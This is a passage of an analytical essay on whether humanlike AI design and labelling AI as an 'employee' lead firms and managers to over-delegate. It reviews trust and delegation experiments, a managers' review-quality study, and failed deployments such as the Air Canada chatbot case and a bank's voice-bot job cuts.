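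A firm can also swing between delegating too much and delegating too little. *When Task Structure Is Ignored* presents a model in which boards under pressure to show progress expand delegation faster than their firms learn how the work needs to change. Risks build up until managers tighten control, and the results disappoint. An observer could judge such a firm reckless one year and timid the next, even though its managers had learned little about which tasks suited the AI.

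### When the AI improves

A firm that was right to reject an AI can lose money if it keeps refusing after the AI improves. The invoice firm was right to reject an unreviewed AI that was 93% reliable, because it would have cost $14.50 an invoice. If a new version is 99% reliable, the cost falls to $2.50, and a firm that still refuses loses $7.50 an invoice. A manager who remembers the old version's mistakes may see no reason to test the new one. Remembering past errors for a long time makes more sense with an employee, because the same person is still doing the work.

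Over-delegation can also become a sound choice without any change in the firm's behavior. A firm that had used the unreviewed AI all along would go from losing $4.50 an invoice to saving $7.50. It would also be right to skip the $2 review that catches 60% of errors, because adding it would now raise the cost per invoice from $2.50 to $3.30.

The original decision was still a bad one, since the firm lost money until the AI improved. A firm also can't safely wait for the next version to correct its mistakes, because average accuracy can rise while one type of invoice remains difficult. The firm has to test each type again to know which ones to hand over now.

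## Does a more humanlike design make people rely on AI more?

If seeing AI as humanlike causes over-delegation, giving an invoice agent a name, a face and a warmer tone should make staff rely on it more, but if automation bias is the cause, these changes should make little difference. In many experiments comparing plain and humanlike designs, mostly with consumers and online volunteers, people often say they trust the humanlike system more, but they don't consistently take its advice more often or hand it more work.

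### Why two meta-analyses seem to disagree

Two recent meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, have opposing results. *The Impact of Anthropomorphism in Artificial Intelligence Agents on Human-Agent Trust* (Zhou, Zhao and Zhao, 2025) combined 62 studies with 18,878 participants and found a moderate positive correlation between humanlike features (appearance, movement, personality and voice) and trust.

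*From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025) found that people accepted humanlike AI less. It collected 287 results from 136 studies with about 119,000 participants. Each result compares how people responded to an AI and to a person doing the same job. On average, people responded 0.15 standard deviations less favourably to the AI. When the AI looked human or used humanlike language, responses to it were a further 0.38 standard deviations less favourable (p = 0.009), after adjusting for other differences between the studies.

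This estimate is fragile because only 18 of the 287 results involved humanlike AI. Without the adjustments, the difference shrinks to 0.15 standard deviations and could easily be chance (p = 0.27). The results also compare AI with people, not humanlike AI with plain AI, so the estimate comes from comparing studies that used different tasks and systems.

Both meta-analyses could be right, because people might trust a chatbot with a face more than one without and still prefer a human adviser to either. The choice in Li and colleagues' data resembles a manager's decision about whether to replace a clerk. The correlation with trust is more relevant when a manager has already accepted the AI and is deciding how carefully to read the agent's memo.

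Neither meta-analysis provides much evidence about what people do at work. Li and colleagues class 160 of their results (56%) as behavioural, but they count intentions to use AI as well as actual use. Only seven results (2%) come from real rather than hypothetical settings. After adjustment, acceptance was 0.27 standard deviations lower in the behavioural results than in those that measured attitudes, so surveys of attitudes may overstate how readily people will use AI.

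The evidence was stronger for the effects of other features than for those of humanlikeness. Acceptance was 0.48 standard deviations higher when people saw the AI as more capable than humans at the task. It was 0.34 standard deviations lower when the AI acted on its own instead of giving advice (153 results covered AI that acted on its own). Staff may therefore resist an AI agent because it acts without them, however humanlike it looks.

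### What people say they trust

*Believing Anthropomorphism* (Cohn, Olanubi and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which 2,165 Americans used a simulated language model and only its design varied. When the model spoke its answers aloud as well as displaying them, people found it more humanlike and rated its information as more accurate. Using "I" instead of "the system" also raised the accuracy ratings and made the information seem less risky, but only in one of the contexts tested. Adding a voice to an agent might therefore affect trust more than changing its pronouns.

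In *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, 1,256 people judged an AI that gave financial advice. Those who found it more humanlike had more confidence in its ability and felt more warmth towards it. People with more of either kind of trust saw less risk in following its advice. But the eight versions of the adviser barely differed in how humanlike people found them, so these links mostly reflect differences between people rather than designs. Someone who trusts easily may also see human traits easily. Causation could also run the other way, as the donation experiments by Hüholt and Szech suggest.

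### Money entrusted to a chatbot

*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* reports an experiment that measured both behaviour and opinions. 2,400 people in the United States, Germany, Japan, India, Egypt and Brazil chatted with GPT-4o about everyday subjects. The most humanlike version had a human name, wrote in a warm, informal tone, paused like a person and asked friendly follow-up questions. The least humanlike version had a robot emoji and gave neutral, factual replies.

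People rated the most humanlike version 0.386 points higher on a five-point scale from machine-like to humanlike. Changing only the appearance and style raised the rating by 0.21 points, and changing only the social behaviour by 0.18.

Participants then received 100 points, worth $2.50, and could send any number of them to the AI. The researchers tripled the points sent, and the AI decided how many to give back. Participants sent almost the same amount to the most and least humanlike versions (p = 0.97). Across the whole sample, they didn't report significantly more trust in the humanlike version either.

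This is strong evidence against a large effect of design on trust. With about 600 people in each group, the experiment rules out an increase of more than roughly 0.12 standard deviations in the money sent. It is weaker evidence against an effect of perceived humanlikeness, because the redesign raised perceived humanlikeness by only about a third of a standard deviation. Suppose each standard deviation of perceived humanlikeness raised trust by 0.3 standard deviations, about what researchers usually call a moderate link. The redesign would then raise trust by about 0.1 standard deviations, which an experiment of this size would detect only about 40% of the time.

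The game also measures trust in the AI's generosity, which matters little in an accounts department. Participants knew that the AI was trying to maximise its own points, so sending it money meant trusting it to share. A manager can trust an agent to match invoices correctly without expecting it to be generous. The survey questions, which included whether people trusted the AI's information to be correct, are more relevant to the manager's decision.

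The results differed by country. Brazilians reported more trust in the more humanlike AI, while Japanese participants reported less trust in a version that had the human name and informal style but not the extra warmth. These differences were in reported trust, not in the money participants sent, and they come from exploratory analysis. With six countries, several versions and many questions, a few differences would probably appear by chance. A multinational firm has some reason to test a design in each country, but not yet to expect a particular result in Brazil or Japan.

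Vendors may have good reasons to build humanlike systems even if the design doesn't increase trust. People wrote more to the humanlike chatbot, apparently because it wrote more to them. In an earlier study of 1,100 people by the same researchers, 80% said they would prefer a more humanlike AI than the one they had just used.

### Taking advice from ChatGPT

A person can see an AI as humanlike because it seems intelligent or because it seems to have feelings. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, measured these two perceptions separately. They asked 410 Americans 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After answering each question, participants saw an answer they believed came from ChatGPT and could switch to it. When the two answers differed, they switched 58% of the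 time.

Participants also rated ChatGPT's capacity for 20 mental states from 1 to 100. The ratings averaged 59 for states related to intelligence, such as memory and reasoning, and 12 for feelings, such as happiness and fear. People who rated its intelligence ten points higher switched to its answers about three percentage points more often, while those who attributed more feeling to it switched slightly less often.

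Participants were also asked whether ChatGPT was conscious. Those who thought it more conscious said they trusted it more in general (a correlation of 0.25), but they were no more likely to take its advice and, if anything, took it a little less (−0.10). Stated trust in ChatGPT's answers on this task, however, had a correlation of 0.58 with switching. A firm could therefore learn more by asking staff how much they trust an agent's invoice matching than by asking how enthusiastic they are about AI in general.

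These are correlations, so they don't show that making ChatGPT seem more intelligent would lead people to follow its advice. People who attributed more consciousness to ChatGPT also used companion apps more often, and frequent users of those apps took less of ChatGPT's advice. Something else about these users might explain both why they saw ChatGPT as more conscious and why they took less of its advice.

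Following the advice wasn't overreliance either. The advice actually came from earlier participants, who were right 62% of the time, about as often as the people they advised. When the two disagreed, each was right about half the time, so always switching would have scored about as well as never switching. The experiment shows whose advice people prefer, but not whether they would accept a mistake from a humanlike AI that they could have caught.

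*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* comes closer to answering that question. In its follow-up experiment, 604 people looked up facts using a language model's answers, some of which contradicted themselves. People who had watched a video presenting language models as machines were less likely to rely on the contradictory answers. Yet that video hardly changed how much of a mind people attributed to language models, whereas a video presenting them as companions did change those beliefs.

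The machine video may have helped because it explained how language models produce text, which gives people a reason to look for errors. If so, a firm might reduce overreliance by explaining how its agent works, even if staff still see it as humanlike.

### Handing over a search

*Humanization of Virtual Assistants and Delegation Choices* (Yang, Palma and Drichoutis, 2023) tests whether an assistant's name affects how much people delegate to it. Participants play a card game in which the best choice can be calculated. One visible card pays 10 tokens. Two hidden cards pay 24 and 40 tokens, and the rest pay nothing. Players can search for the best card themselves or delegate the search to an assistant.

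A player who searches chooses a probability of success, E, and pays 25E² tokens for it. A successful search wins the 40-token card, and a failed one leaves the visible card. The expected payoff is

10 + 30E − 25E²

which is highest at E = 0.6, where it comes to 19 tokens. The assistant searches for free but always picks the 24-token card when it succeeds. If it succeeds with probability e, delegating pays 10 + 14e on average. Delegating is therefore better only if the assistant succeeds more than about 64% of the time.

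Each of the 660 players played ten rounds with an assistant that succeeded 60% of the time and ten with one that succeeded 80%. For some players the assistant was a computer program, and for others it was a person whose earlier choices the researchers had recorded. The assistant was called Jennifer or Charles, or had no name.

| Assistant | Share delegating when it succeeds 60% of the time (searching pays more) | Share delegating when it succeeds 80% of the time (delegating pays more) |
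|---|---|---|
| Virtual, no name | 62.5% | 74.1% |
| Virtual, "Jennifer" | 62.4% | 69.6% |
| Virtual, "Charles" | 57.7% | 67.7% |
| Person, no name | 53.2% | 63.0% |
| Person, "Jennifer" | 53.9% | 69.4% |
| Person, "Charles" | 61.7% | 69.0% |

Players delegated to the weaker virtual assistant far more often than they should have, but giving it a name didn't make this worse. Names seem to have reduced delegation to the better virtual assistant when delegating was the right choice. That drop is statistically significant in Yang and colleagues' simple tests, but these tests appear to treat one player's ten choices as coming from ten different people. In their regressions, which correct for this, names had no significant effect on delegation to virtual assistants among players as a whole. Among women, the name "Charles" reduced delegation to the weaker virtual assistant by 13 percentage points.

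The names did make the virtual assistants seem more human. But in a second experiment with 637 people, giving the assistant a name made no clear difference to how competent and helpful people found it. A higher success rate raised that rating by about three quarters of a point on a seven-point scale.

Some of the apparent over-delegation may just be caution. A player who searches optimally ends up with either 31 tokens or 1, while the weaker assistant delivers either 24 or 10. Delegating to it costs only 0.6 tokens (six cents) on average, and a cautious player might sensibly accept that to avoid the risk of ending up with 1.

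### Handing over a piece of writing

Humanlike design increased reliance in an experiment on writing. In *The role of perceived anthropomorphism and anthropomorphic design elements*, 397 people wrote personal and professional texts with AI systems that varied in how humanlike they were. With the more humanlike design, people prompted the AI more often and used more of its text, particularly in professional tasks. They also found it more trustworthy and intelligent.

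The result shows that people relied on the AI more, but not whether doing so was a mistake, since a poor writer with a good AI should probably use a lot of its text.

People also underestimated how much the AI had contributed, especially in professional tasks and when the AI was humanlike. This could cause problems in a firm even if the writing is good, because an employee who believes a client report is mostly their own work may not check the paragraphs the AI wrote. If a manager asks how much of the report came from AI, the employee will unintentionally understate it.

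The same paper includes a survey of 1,007 people. *Handing over the Pen?*, by Luther and Kimmerle, describes what appears to be the same survey. Respondents chose, on a four-point scale, how much AI help they would want with eight writing tasks. Those who saw AI as more humanlike or more trustworthy wanted more help. Seeing AI as intelligent made no difference, which seems to contradict the result with ChatGPT's advice. But the analysis estimated all these effects together, so if people trust AI partly because they think it is intelligent, the trust rating would account for much of the effect of intelligence.

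### Apparent competence or apparent feeling?

The researchers who ran the six-country experiment think their redesign failed to raise trust because it made the chatbot seem more human but no more competent. The experiments on delegation fit this explanation. Giving the card-game assistant a name didn't change how competent it seemed, and people delegated no more to it. The humanlike writing assistant seemed more intelligent, and people used more of its text. In Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment, people also expected better results from "Morgan" than from the black box before either had solved a problem.

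This favours a narrower version of the first view, that a friendly design is dangerous when it makes the agent seem more able than it is. A cold, expert manner that does the same could be just as dangerous.

But believing that an AI is intelligent may have little to do with seeing it as human. Someone who rates ChatGPT highly for memory and knowledge may expect it to be right, as they would a reference book, and follow it for that reason. Defenders of the automation-bias view would also expect this. To support the first view, researchers would need to show that people infer the AI's ability from its human traits, as Dreyfuss and Raux tried to do by comparing expectations on easy and hard problems.

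None of these experiments varied apparent competence and apparent feeling independently. Researchers could do this by giving the same advice in four styles: warm and expert, warm and hesitant, cold and expert, and cold and hesitant. If the expert styles increased acceptance of wrong advice equally, whether warm or cold, firms could worry less about friendliness and more about unjustified confidence.

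Seeing AI as able to feel may still affect reliance in ways a population quiz can't show. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that people might value a capacity for emotion more when they want advice about relationships or mental health. They also cite work by de Visser and colleagues, who found that people lost less trust in an agent after seeing it make mistakes if it was more humanlike. A firm might therefore see no difference in how much staff rely on a plain and a humanlike agent in the first week, but a large difference after several errors, when staff should be checking more carefully.

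### From consumers to firms

Humanlike design may matter less at work. Li and colleagues analysed consumer and professional uses separately and found that most features of AI, including humanlikeness, affected acceptance mainly among consumers. Zhou and colleagues found that humanlike appearance and personality had weaker links with trust in organisational settings than elsewhere, but a humanlike voice had a stronger one. Together with Cohn and colleagues' experiment, this makes voice a good feature for firms to test first.

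The writing experiment suggests the opposite, since its humanlike design had more effect in professional tasks than in personal ones. But participants in an experiment have no real client and don't have to defend their text to a manager.

Expertise may explain part of the difference. In *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, people with little financial knowledge who found the AI adviser more humanlike had more confidence in its ability and so saw less risk in its advice, while those with more financial knowledge saw more risk. If staff react the same way, a humanlike invoice agent might worry an experienced accountant but reassure a manager from another department who occasionally approves payments. The study measured perceptions, though, not whether anyone followed bad advice.

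A manager's position could matter too. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* cites research by Kim and McGill, who found that giving gambling machines human features made the risk seem smaller to people who felt powerful and larger to people who felt powerless. An executive who decides how much authority to give an agent might therefore see less risk in it than the clerk who works with it, although findings about gambling machines may not apply to accounting systems.

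Talay's *Is Your Co-Worker Human Enough to Trust?* describes a planned experiment at Leeds University Business School in which participants would act as HR professionals and assess job candidates with help from an AI. The AI would have either a humanlike avatar or a basic chatbot interface, and either high or lower accuracy. Talay plans to record how often participants follow the AI's recommendations, how quickly they decide, and whether they show physical signs of stress. The description gives no results.

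Varying the AI's accuracy as well as its appearance is a good idea. If the avatar made people follow the accurate AI more but not the inaccurate one, it would improve their decisions. If it made them follow both more, it could help firms whose AI is accurate and hurt firms whose AI isn't. But Talay made the hiring task deliberately ambiguous, so it may be hard to say which wrong recommendations a careful recruiter should have caught.

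For the invoice firm, each invoice costs $8.10 when the AI is 93% reliable and a $2 review catches 60% of its errors. If a humanlike design lowered the catch rate to 50%, the cost would rise to $9.50, adding $140,000 a year on 100,000 invoices. Using the AI would still be cheaper than paying the clerk $10 an invoice. It would become more expensive than the clerk only if the design pushed the catch rate below about 46%.

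## Do managers check work less carefully when AI is called an employee?

In the most direct test on managers so far, calling an AI system an employee made no clear difference, on average, to how well they checked its work. Wiles and colleagues gave HR and finance managers the same flawed documents and varied only the stated author. The label seemed to matter only for the minority of managers whose firms already list AI agents on their organisational charts. They were worse at finding errors in drafts labelled as an AI employee's than in drafts labelled as an AI tool's. Several published summaries report that result as if it applied to all managers.

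### How many managers work with "AI employees"

Before the experiment, Wiles and colleagues surveyed 1,261 managers, directors and executives. They came from the United States, Canada and the European Union, according to Krass's *Adding AI to the Org Chart*. Of those surveyed, 31% said leaders in their organisation presented AI as an employee or teammate, and 23% said their organisation listed AI agents on an organisational or workflow chart. The bank BNY Mellon, for example, says it has "digital employees" on its payments team.

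These are shares of managers. The share of firms is probably lower, because large firms have more managers and seem more likely to adopt the practice. Of the managers who reported AI agents on an org chart, 31% worked for companies with more than 10,000 staff, compared with 17% of those who reported none.

The 23% may also include some fairly weak cases. The question covered "org and/or work charts", so a manager could have said yes because a workflow diagram had a box for a piece of software. Of the managers who said yes, only 51% said their organisation presents AI as a teammate, while 76% said it presents AI as a tool (they could give both answers).

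### The same documents from a tool, an AI employee and a person

About a week after the survey, 857 of the managers returned for the experiment, and Wiles and colleagues analysed the 813 who passed an attention check. Their draft paper dates the experiment to January 2025, but that must be a misprint, because Bedard's preregistration, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (2026), scheduled it for 9 to 16 January 2026.

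Finance managers reviewed budgets and HR managers reviewed job descriptions. Each had 20 minutes to check as many of five documents as they could and flag any errors. One group read that they had used an AI tool to write the drafts. Another read that the drafts came from ALEX-3, an AI employee who reported to them and appeared on their department's organisational chart. The third group read that the drafts came from Alex, a human employee in the same position.

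The main measure of review quality was the F1 score, which combines recall (the share of the planted errors that a manager flagged) and precision (the share of the manager's flags that pointed to real errors).

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a budget has 100 lines, 20 of them wrong. A manager flags ten lines, and seven of those are real errors. Precision is 0.70, recall is 0.35 and F1 is 0.47. A less careful manager also flags ten lines but finds only six real errors, which gives an F1 of 0.40. Flagging all 100 lines would catch every error, but F1 would be only 0.33 because 80 of the flags would be false alarms.

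The effects below are differences between the AI employee group and the AI tool group, with F1 multiplied by 100.

| | All managers | Firms without AI agents on a chart | Firms with AI agents on a chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 with the tool label | 48 | 49 | 44 |
| Effect of the AI employee label | −0.4 | +1.5 | −6.9 |
| Asked for costly further review, tool label | 46% | 45% | 50% |
| Effect of the AI employee label | +2.6 points | −3.1 points | +22.1 points |
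| Responsibility managers gave themselves, tool label | 59% | 62% | 51% |
| Effect of the AI employee label | −1.7 points | +0.5 points | −9.3 points |
| Responsibility managers gave the AI, tool label | 14% | 12% | 19% |
| Effect of the AI employee label | +3.2 points | +1.7 points | +8.4 points |

None of the effects in the first column is statistically significant at the 5% level. Based on the reported standard error, an average drop in accuracy (F1) of more than about four points is unlikely. But about a quarter of the tool group couldn't correctly say afterwards who had drafted the documents, so the average may understate how the label affects managers who notice it.

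### Where AI agents are already on the chart

Among managers whose firms list AI agents on their org charts, the 6.9-point drop in F1 is about the same as the difference between the two managers in the budget example. These managers missed more errors, with recall falling from 37% to about 30%. A larger share of their flags were also false alarms, with precision falling from 70% to about 62%.

Recall matters more to a firm like the earlier invoice company, where a missed error costs $200 and a false alarm wastes a few minutes. If its AI is 93% reliable, a fall in recall from 37% to 30% would add about $1 to the cost of each invoice. But even when these managers thought a tool had written the drafts, their recall was 37%, below the 46% the firm needs for the AI to be cheaper than a clerk. Weak checking was a bigger problem in this experiment than the label, though the managers might have done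 better with more than 20 minutes.

The increase in requests for further review is harder to judge. Almost every manager wanted a second reviewer when there was no penalty for asking, so Wiles and colleagues also offered a version in which managers who asked gained three tickets if they had caught fewer than half of the errors and lost three if they had caught more than half. Since the average manager caught about 41%, asking was often the right decision. In firms that put AI agents on their org charts, the AI employee label made managers about 17 percentage points more likely to choose correctly whether to ask.

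The extra reviews could make up for the weaker checking. Suppose a second reviewer catches 37% of the errors that the first one missed, whatever the label. With the tool label, half of the documents get a second review, and the firm catches about 49% of all errors. With the AI employee label, the first reviewer catches only 30%, but 72% of documents get a second review. The firm again catches about 49% of all errors, but it pays for 22 more reviews per hundred documents.

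That calculation is optimistic, because the second reviewer might also skim after seeing the words "AI employee". In a later version of the paper, which the blogger Ragnar Heil summarised in November 2026, Wiles and colleagues call this behaviour a "hot potato" effect and acknowledge that they did not observe the later review or the documents' final quality.

### The label did not change how much authority managers would give AI

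After the task, managers recommended how much authority to give an assistant like the one they had just used, from full autonomy to no use at all. In the tool group, about 42% recommended letting it make at least some decisions without a person. The figure was 5.6 percentage points higher with the AI employee label, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The difference was about the same in firms that list AI agents on their organization charts.

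The question could detect a difference, since managers who thought a person had written the drafts were 23 points more likely than the tool group to recommend giving the assistant authority. The AI employee label may still have had a moderate effect, as the data are consistent with an increase of up to about 13 points. But there is no sign that managers began to see ALEX-3 as deserving the trust they would give Alex.

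The label also made almost no difference to how managers would spend money. When asked to choose between hiring more staff and investing the same amount in the AI system, 88% of managers in the group where the AI was called a tool chose the system. The share differed by only half a percentage point in the group where it was called an employee.

Press coverage has largely missed these results, which matter a good deal to whether humanlike presentation causes over-delegation. The experiment provides evidence about how carefully managers review work after a firm has decided to use AI, but little evidence that a job title persuades managers to give AI more tasks or power.

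Reviewing AI's work less carefully is, in one sense, a way of delegating to it. Wiles and colleagues borrow a distinction from the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, effective control over the decision. A manager who signs whatever ALEX-3 produces keeps formal authority but gives up real authority. Managers can do this without choosing to, so asking them how much authority AI should have won't reveal it.

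Firms may call AI an employee because they hope it will make staff more willing to adopt AI. The label didn't increase willingness in the experiment, but about 89% of the tool group already wanted to adopt AI tools, so there was little room for an increase. The label did raise the share of managers who would be comfortable managing an AI employee, from 58% to about 69%.

### How much weight the subgroup can bear

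If managers from firms that list AI agents on their org charts returned for the experiment at the same rate as everyone else, only about 60 of them were in each group. The paper's graphs also show 90% confidence intervals, which are narrower than the usual 95% and make the effects look more certain.

A fair test compares the label's effect in the two kinds of firm. Based on the reported standard errors, the p-value for the difference is about 0.004 for requests for review and 0.03 for F1, the accuracy measure. For responsibility, it is about 0.06 for the share managers gave themselves and 0.08 for the share they gave the AI. The result for requests is fairly strong. The drop in accuracy, the most publicized result, would not be significant after a standard correction for just two comparisons.

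Researchers who test enough subgroups can usually find one with a large effect even when they find no average effect, and registering a study in advance is meant to guard against this. Bedard's public registration lists the outcomes and three characteristics used to balance the groups (HR or finance, how often managers review work, and how often they use AI). It doesn't mention organisational charts, and the full analysis plan isn't public. Heil writes that the split by organisational chart was not the primary one the researchers had registered.

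Wiles and colleagues have a sensible reason for singling out firms that have given AI agents an official place. They argue that "AI employee" is believable in these firms but an empty phrase in most others. The argument would be more convincing if they had made it publicly before seeing the data. A second experiment, with enough managers from these firms, would settle the matter better than further analysis of the first.

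Firms also choose whether to put AI agents on their org charts, so it's unclear whether the chart is why the label mattered in firms that do. This doesn't undermine the comparison between labels, because managers in these firms received their label at random. But these firms are larger, and their managers use AI more. Wiles and colleagues found that none of daily AI use, working in technology or firm size accounted for the pattern. Their March draft reports no such check for seniority, although 43% of respondents from these firms were middle managers, compared with 30% elsewhere. Middle managers may be more used to passing doubtful documents upwards.

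ALEX-3 was also fictional. The managers read a paragraph about it, worked for at most 20 minutes and faced no consequences at their own firms. Managers would see a real AI employee's record over time. They might start checking its work closely if they kept finding mistakes like these, but a long run of good work could make them much less careful than the description of ALEX-3 did.

Three of the four authors work for the BCG Henderson Institute, the think tank of the consultancy BCG. The result suits BCG, which sells advice on reorganising work around AI, though it is awkward for companies that sell "AI employees". The draft paper reports the null average result clearly in its introduction, which is reassuring, but its abstract gives only the results for the two kinds of firm, and BCG's publicity has been less careful.

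### Why 16%, 17% and 18% all circulate

In Wiles and colleagues' March 2026 draft, marked as preliminary, F1 in the subgroup falls by 0.069 from 0.44, a 16% drop. HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* gives the same figure for the version published in July. Heil, summarizing the later version, reports that 17% fewer errors were detected.

BCG's *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026), a notice for an article in *Harvard Business Review*, says managers identified 18% fewer errors. A count of errors caught is closer to recall than to F1, and recall fell by about 19% in the March draft, so the 18% may come from a slightly different analysis of recall. False alarms also lower F1, so a 16% fall in F1 does not mean managers caught 16% fewer errors.

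These differences are small, and leaving out the subgroup misleads readers far more. The BCG notice attributes the 18% to "a study of more than 1,200 managers", but that was the size of the whole survey, and the figure comes from a comparison among perhaps 120 people. BCG's *How AI "Employees" Reshape Workplace Behavior* (2026) repeats it for a *Wall Street Journal* article. O'Donnell (2026), in *AI agents are not your "coworkers"*, tells readers that they would do a worse job with an AI coworker if they are anything like the managers in the study, though most of those managers did no worse. Krass and HCAMag explain that the effect appeared only in the subgroup.

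A summary by Kropp, Bedard and colleagues goes further and says that in a randomised experiment, humanising AI eroded "professional identity and trust". In the March draft, the evidence about identity and trust comes from the survey rather than the experiment. Managers whose leaders called AI a teammate tended to report more worry about their jobs and less trust in how the company would use AI. The label itself may worry people, or the firms that use it may also be the ones planning to cut staff.

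If a firm doesn't already list AI agents on its org chart, the best estimate from the experiment is that renaming an AI tool "Alex" would not change how many errors staff catch. Someone who read only the summaries might expect staff to catch 18% fewer.

### Blaming something that cannot be punished

Wiles and colleagues explain the subgroup result through perceived accountability. People tend to check more carefully when they expect to answer for a mistake. Managers think of what they produce with a tool, such as a spreadsheet, as their own work, but they see an employee's draft as the employee's work and expect the employee to answer for mistakes in it. In HCAMag, Wiles compares calling AI an employee to calling your spreadsheet Steve and at some point believing that Steve made the mistake.

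If Alex is a human employee, the firm can hold him responsible by retraining him, withholding a bonus or dismissing him. Matthew Kropp, one of the authors, told Fortune (2026) that none of this works on software, so a person has to remain responsible for the process. Wiles and colleagues call the gap between whom people blame and whom a firm can hold responsible an "accountability wedge". One manager they interviewed said that the firm wouldn't penalise the AI for a mistake, but that the mistake was "not on you as a human" either, which would leave only the firm to bear the loss.

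Managers still held themselves partly responsible when the AI was called an employee. Wiles and colleagues asked them to divide 100 points of responsibility among themselves, their team, the AI system and the organisation's leaders. In firms that put AI agents on their organisation charts, managers who saw the AI labelled an employee gave themselves about 42 points and the AI about 27.

Another result in the paper doesn't fit this explanation well. In firms with up to 1,000 staff, managers shifted a statistically significant 5.5 points or so of responsibility to the AI when it was called an employee, yet their F1 scores didn't fall. This is one result among many, but it suggests that people can blame an AI more without checking its work any less.

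Managers may instead take the label as a sign that somebody has already vouched for the system. According to HCAMag, managers tend to assume that their organisation wouldn't have assigned them a bad AI employee. If a firm tests its agents before putting them on the organisation chart, that assumption could be reasonable, and managers who check less would be responding to evidence about quality.

The wording of the experiment makes this reading more plausible. The finance managers in the tool group read that they had "recently started using" the tool, while ALEX-3 was described as having been on the team for six months. Six months in a job suggests that the work has been at least acceptable, so a manager might check a newer tool more closely regardless of the label.

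However, managers didn't feel more confident about signing off ALEX-3's drafts, as they should have if they thought it was better. They also didn't recommend giving it significantly more authority. And if the first draft had seemed so reliable, it would be odd to pay for a second reviewer. Wiles told HCAMag that managers feel checking the AI's work is no longer their job, and that they don't necessarily think the work is good.

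This evidence only modestly favours the paper's account. The confidence measure is imprecise in such a small subgroup. Lighter checking, whatever its cause, could also explain the requests for review, because a manager who had skimmed the documents could guess that they had caught fewer than half of the errors and claim the tickets.

Managers could also check less to save effort, like the workers in the model by Huang and colleagues. Managers in firms that put AI agents on their org charts may have learned that nobody blames them for an agent's mistakes, and so checked less in the experiment too. This would support the view that incentives drive over-delegation and that the label reminds managers who gets the blame.

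A follow-up experiment could separate these explanations. It would describe the tool and the AI employee as equally established, and tell some managers in each group the system's measured reliability. If the label affects checking by suggesting quality, the difference in checking should largely disappear among those managers. Other managers could be told that they would personally answer for any errors. If the difference disappeared among them, responsibility would be the better explanation.

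None of these explanations requires managers to see ALEX-3 as humanlike, and Wiles and colleagues did not measure whether they did. If the label made the AI seem more like a person, managers should have reviewed its drafts more like they reviewed Alex's. In firms that chart AI agents, F1 was about five points higher for Alex than for the tool, and about seven points lower for ALEX-3 than for the tool. Part of the gap between Alex and ALEX-3 may have arisen because the finance managers read that Alex was a recent hire, which is a good reason to check someone's work. Still, the gap is hard to reconcile with the idea that these managers treated the AI as they would a human employee.

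## What failed AI deployments show about the cause

Most experiments on humanlike AI don't put jobs, customers or much money at risk. Failed deployments do, but firms seldom try the same system under two labels, so an outsider has to infer from other evidence why a firm relied on its AI as much as it did.

Five failures between 2022 and 2025 left enough documents or public statements to try to work out why the firms delegated as they did. For each, we ask what work the firm delegated, how humanlike the system or its presentation was, what reliability anyone had measured beforehand, what the decision-makers said they believed, and what else could explain the choice. Most of the answers point to cost, poor checking or bad forecasts, but in two cases there are hints that somebody expected software to behave as a person would.

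### An airline chatbot that contradicted the airline's website

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares after a death in the family. It replied that customers could travel first and apply for the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but linked to a page on the same website that ruled this out. Moffatt bought two flights, and Air Canada refused the discount. In the small-claims case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$812.02.

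Air Canada had let the chatbot state company policy to customers with no employee in between. The airline did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it was. ChatGPT came out later that month, so the chatbot may have picked from prewritten answers. Both sides accepted that Moffatt had not been chatting with an employee. The tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and the decision mentions no accuracy tests.

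The case is best known for an argument about who was responsible. The tribunal said Air Canada had in effect suggested that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions, and it rejected this, holding that the chatbot was just part of the website. As the decision reports it, the airline claimed that it wasn't liable for information from any of its "agents, servants, or representatives". That claim would have covered a telephone clerk too, so it doesn't show that the airline was treating the chatbot as a person. The airline also made the argument after the event, to avoid paying a refund, so it is weak evidence of what managers believed when they installed the chatbot.

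One wrong answer doesn't show that using the chatbot was a mistake. If each conversation saved the airline $5 on a phone call, an $812 error would cancel the savings from about 160 conversations, and most errors would cost less. The airline's failure to catch the error is harder to defend, because the same wrong answer could mislead every customer who asked the question, and an employee could have compared it with the linked page in a few minutes.

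A person might not have done better either. The tribunal's decision contains two addition errors, each of $10 and both in the airline's favour. By its own figures, the damages should have been $670.88, not $650.88.

### A bank that cut jobs while calls were rising

In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia told a union that it would cut 90 roles. American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure* reports that the bank planned to replace 45 of them with a voice bot on its customer enquiries line. The bot was reportedly named Bumblebee, according to ITPro, which also reports the bank's claim that the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. Its voice and name make the bot fairly humanlike.

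The bank reversed the 45 job cuts in August. *WIN*, a Finance Sector Union notice to members, describes rising call volumes, staff on overtime and team leaders answering phones. The union had taken the bank to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's employment tribunal, because the bank wouldn't share its call figures. The bank told Information Age that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the roles were not redundant. According to the union, managers admitted they hadn't properly considered that the increase in calls would continue for months.

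Both sides could have been right, because the bot might have handled 2,000 calls a week while total calls rose by more than that. In that case the bank misjudged how many customers would call, but may have judged the bot's abilities correctly.

The bank's figure of 2,000 calls is also hard to reconcile with cutting 45 jobs. At 38 hours each, 45 people work 1,710 hours a week, so 2,000 calls would fill their time only if each call took about 51 minutes. Even if staff spent half their hours waiting for calls or doing other work, each call would have to last nearly 26 minutes. The bank may have counted other savings. But a manager could have questioned the cuts from those two numbers alone, without knowing anything about AI.

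Nothing the bank said suggests that its managers thought of the bot as a person. Saving 45 salaries could explain the decision by itself, and could also have made managers less inclined to question a call figure that supported it.

### An AI described as a forgetful employee

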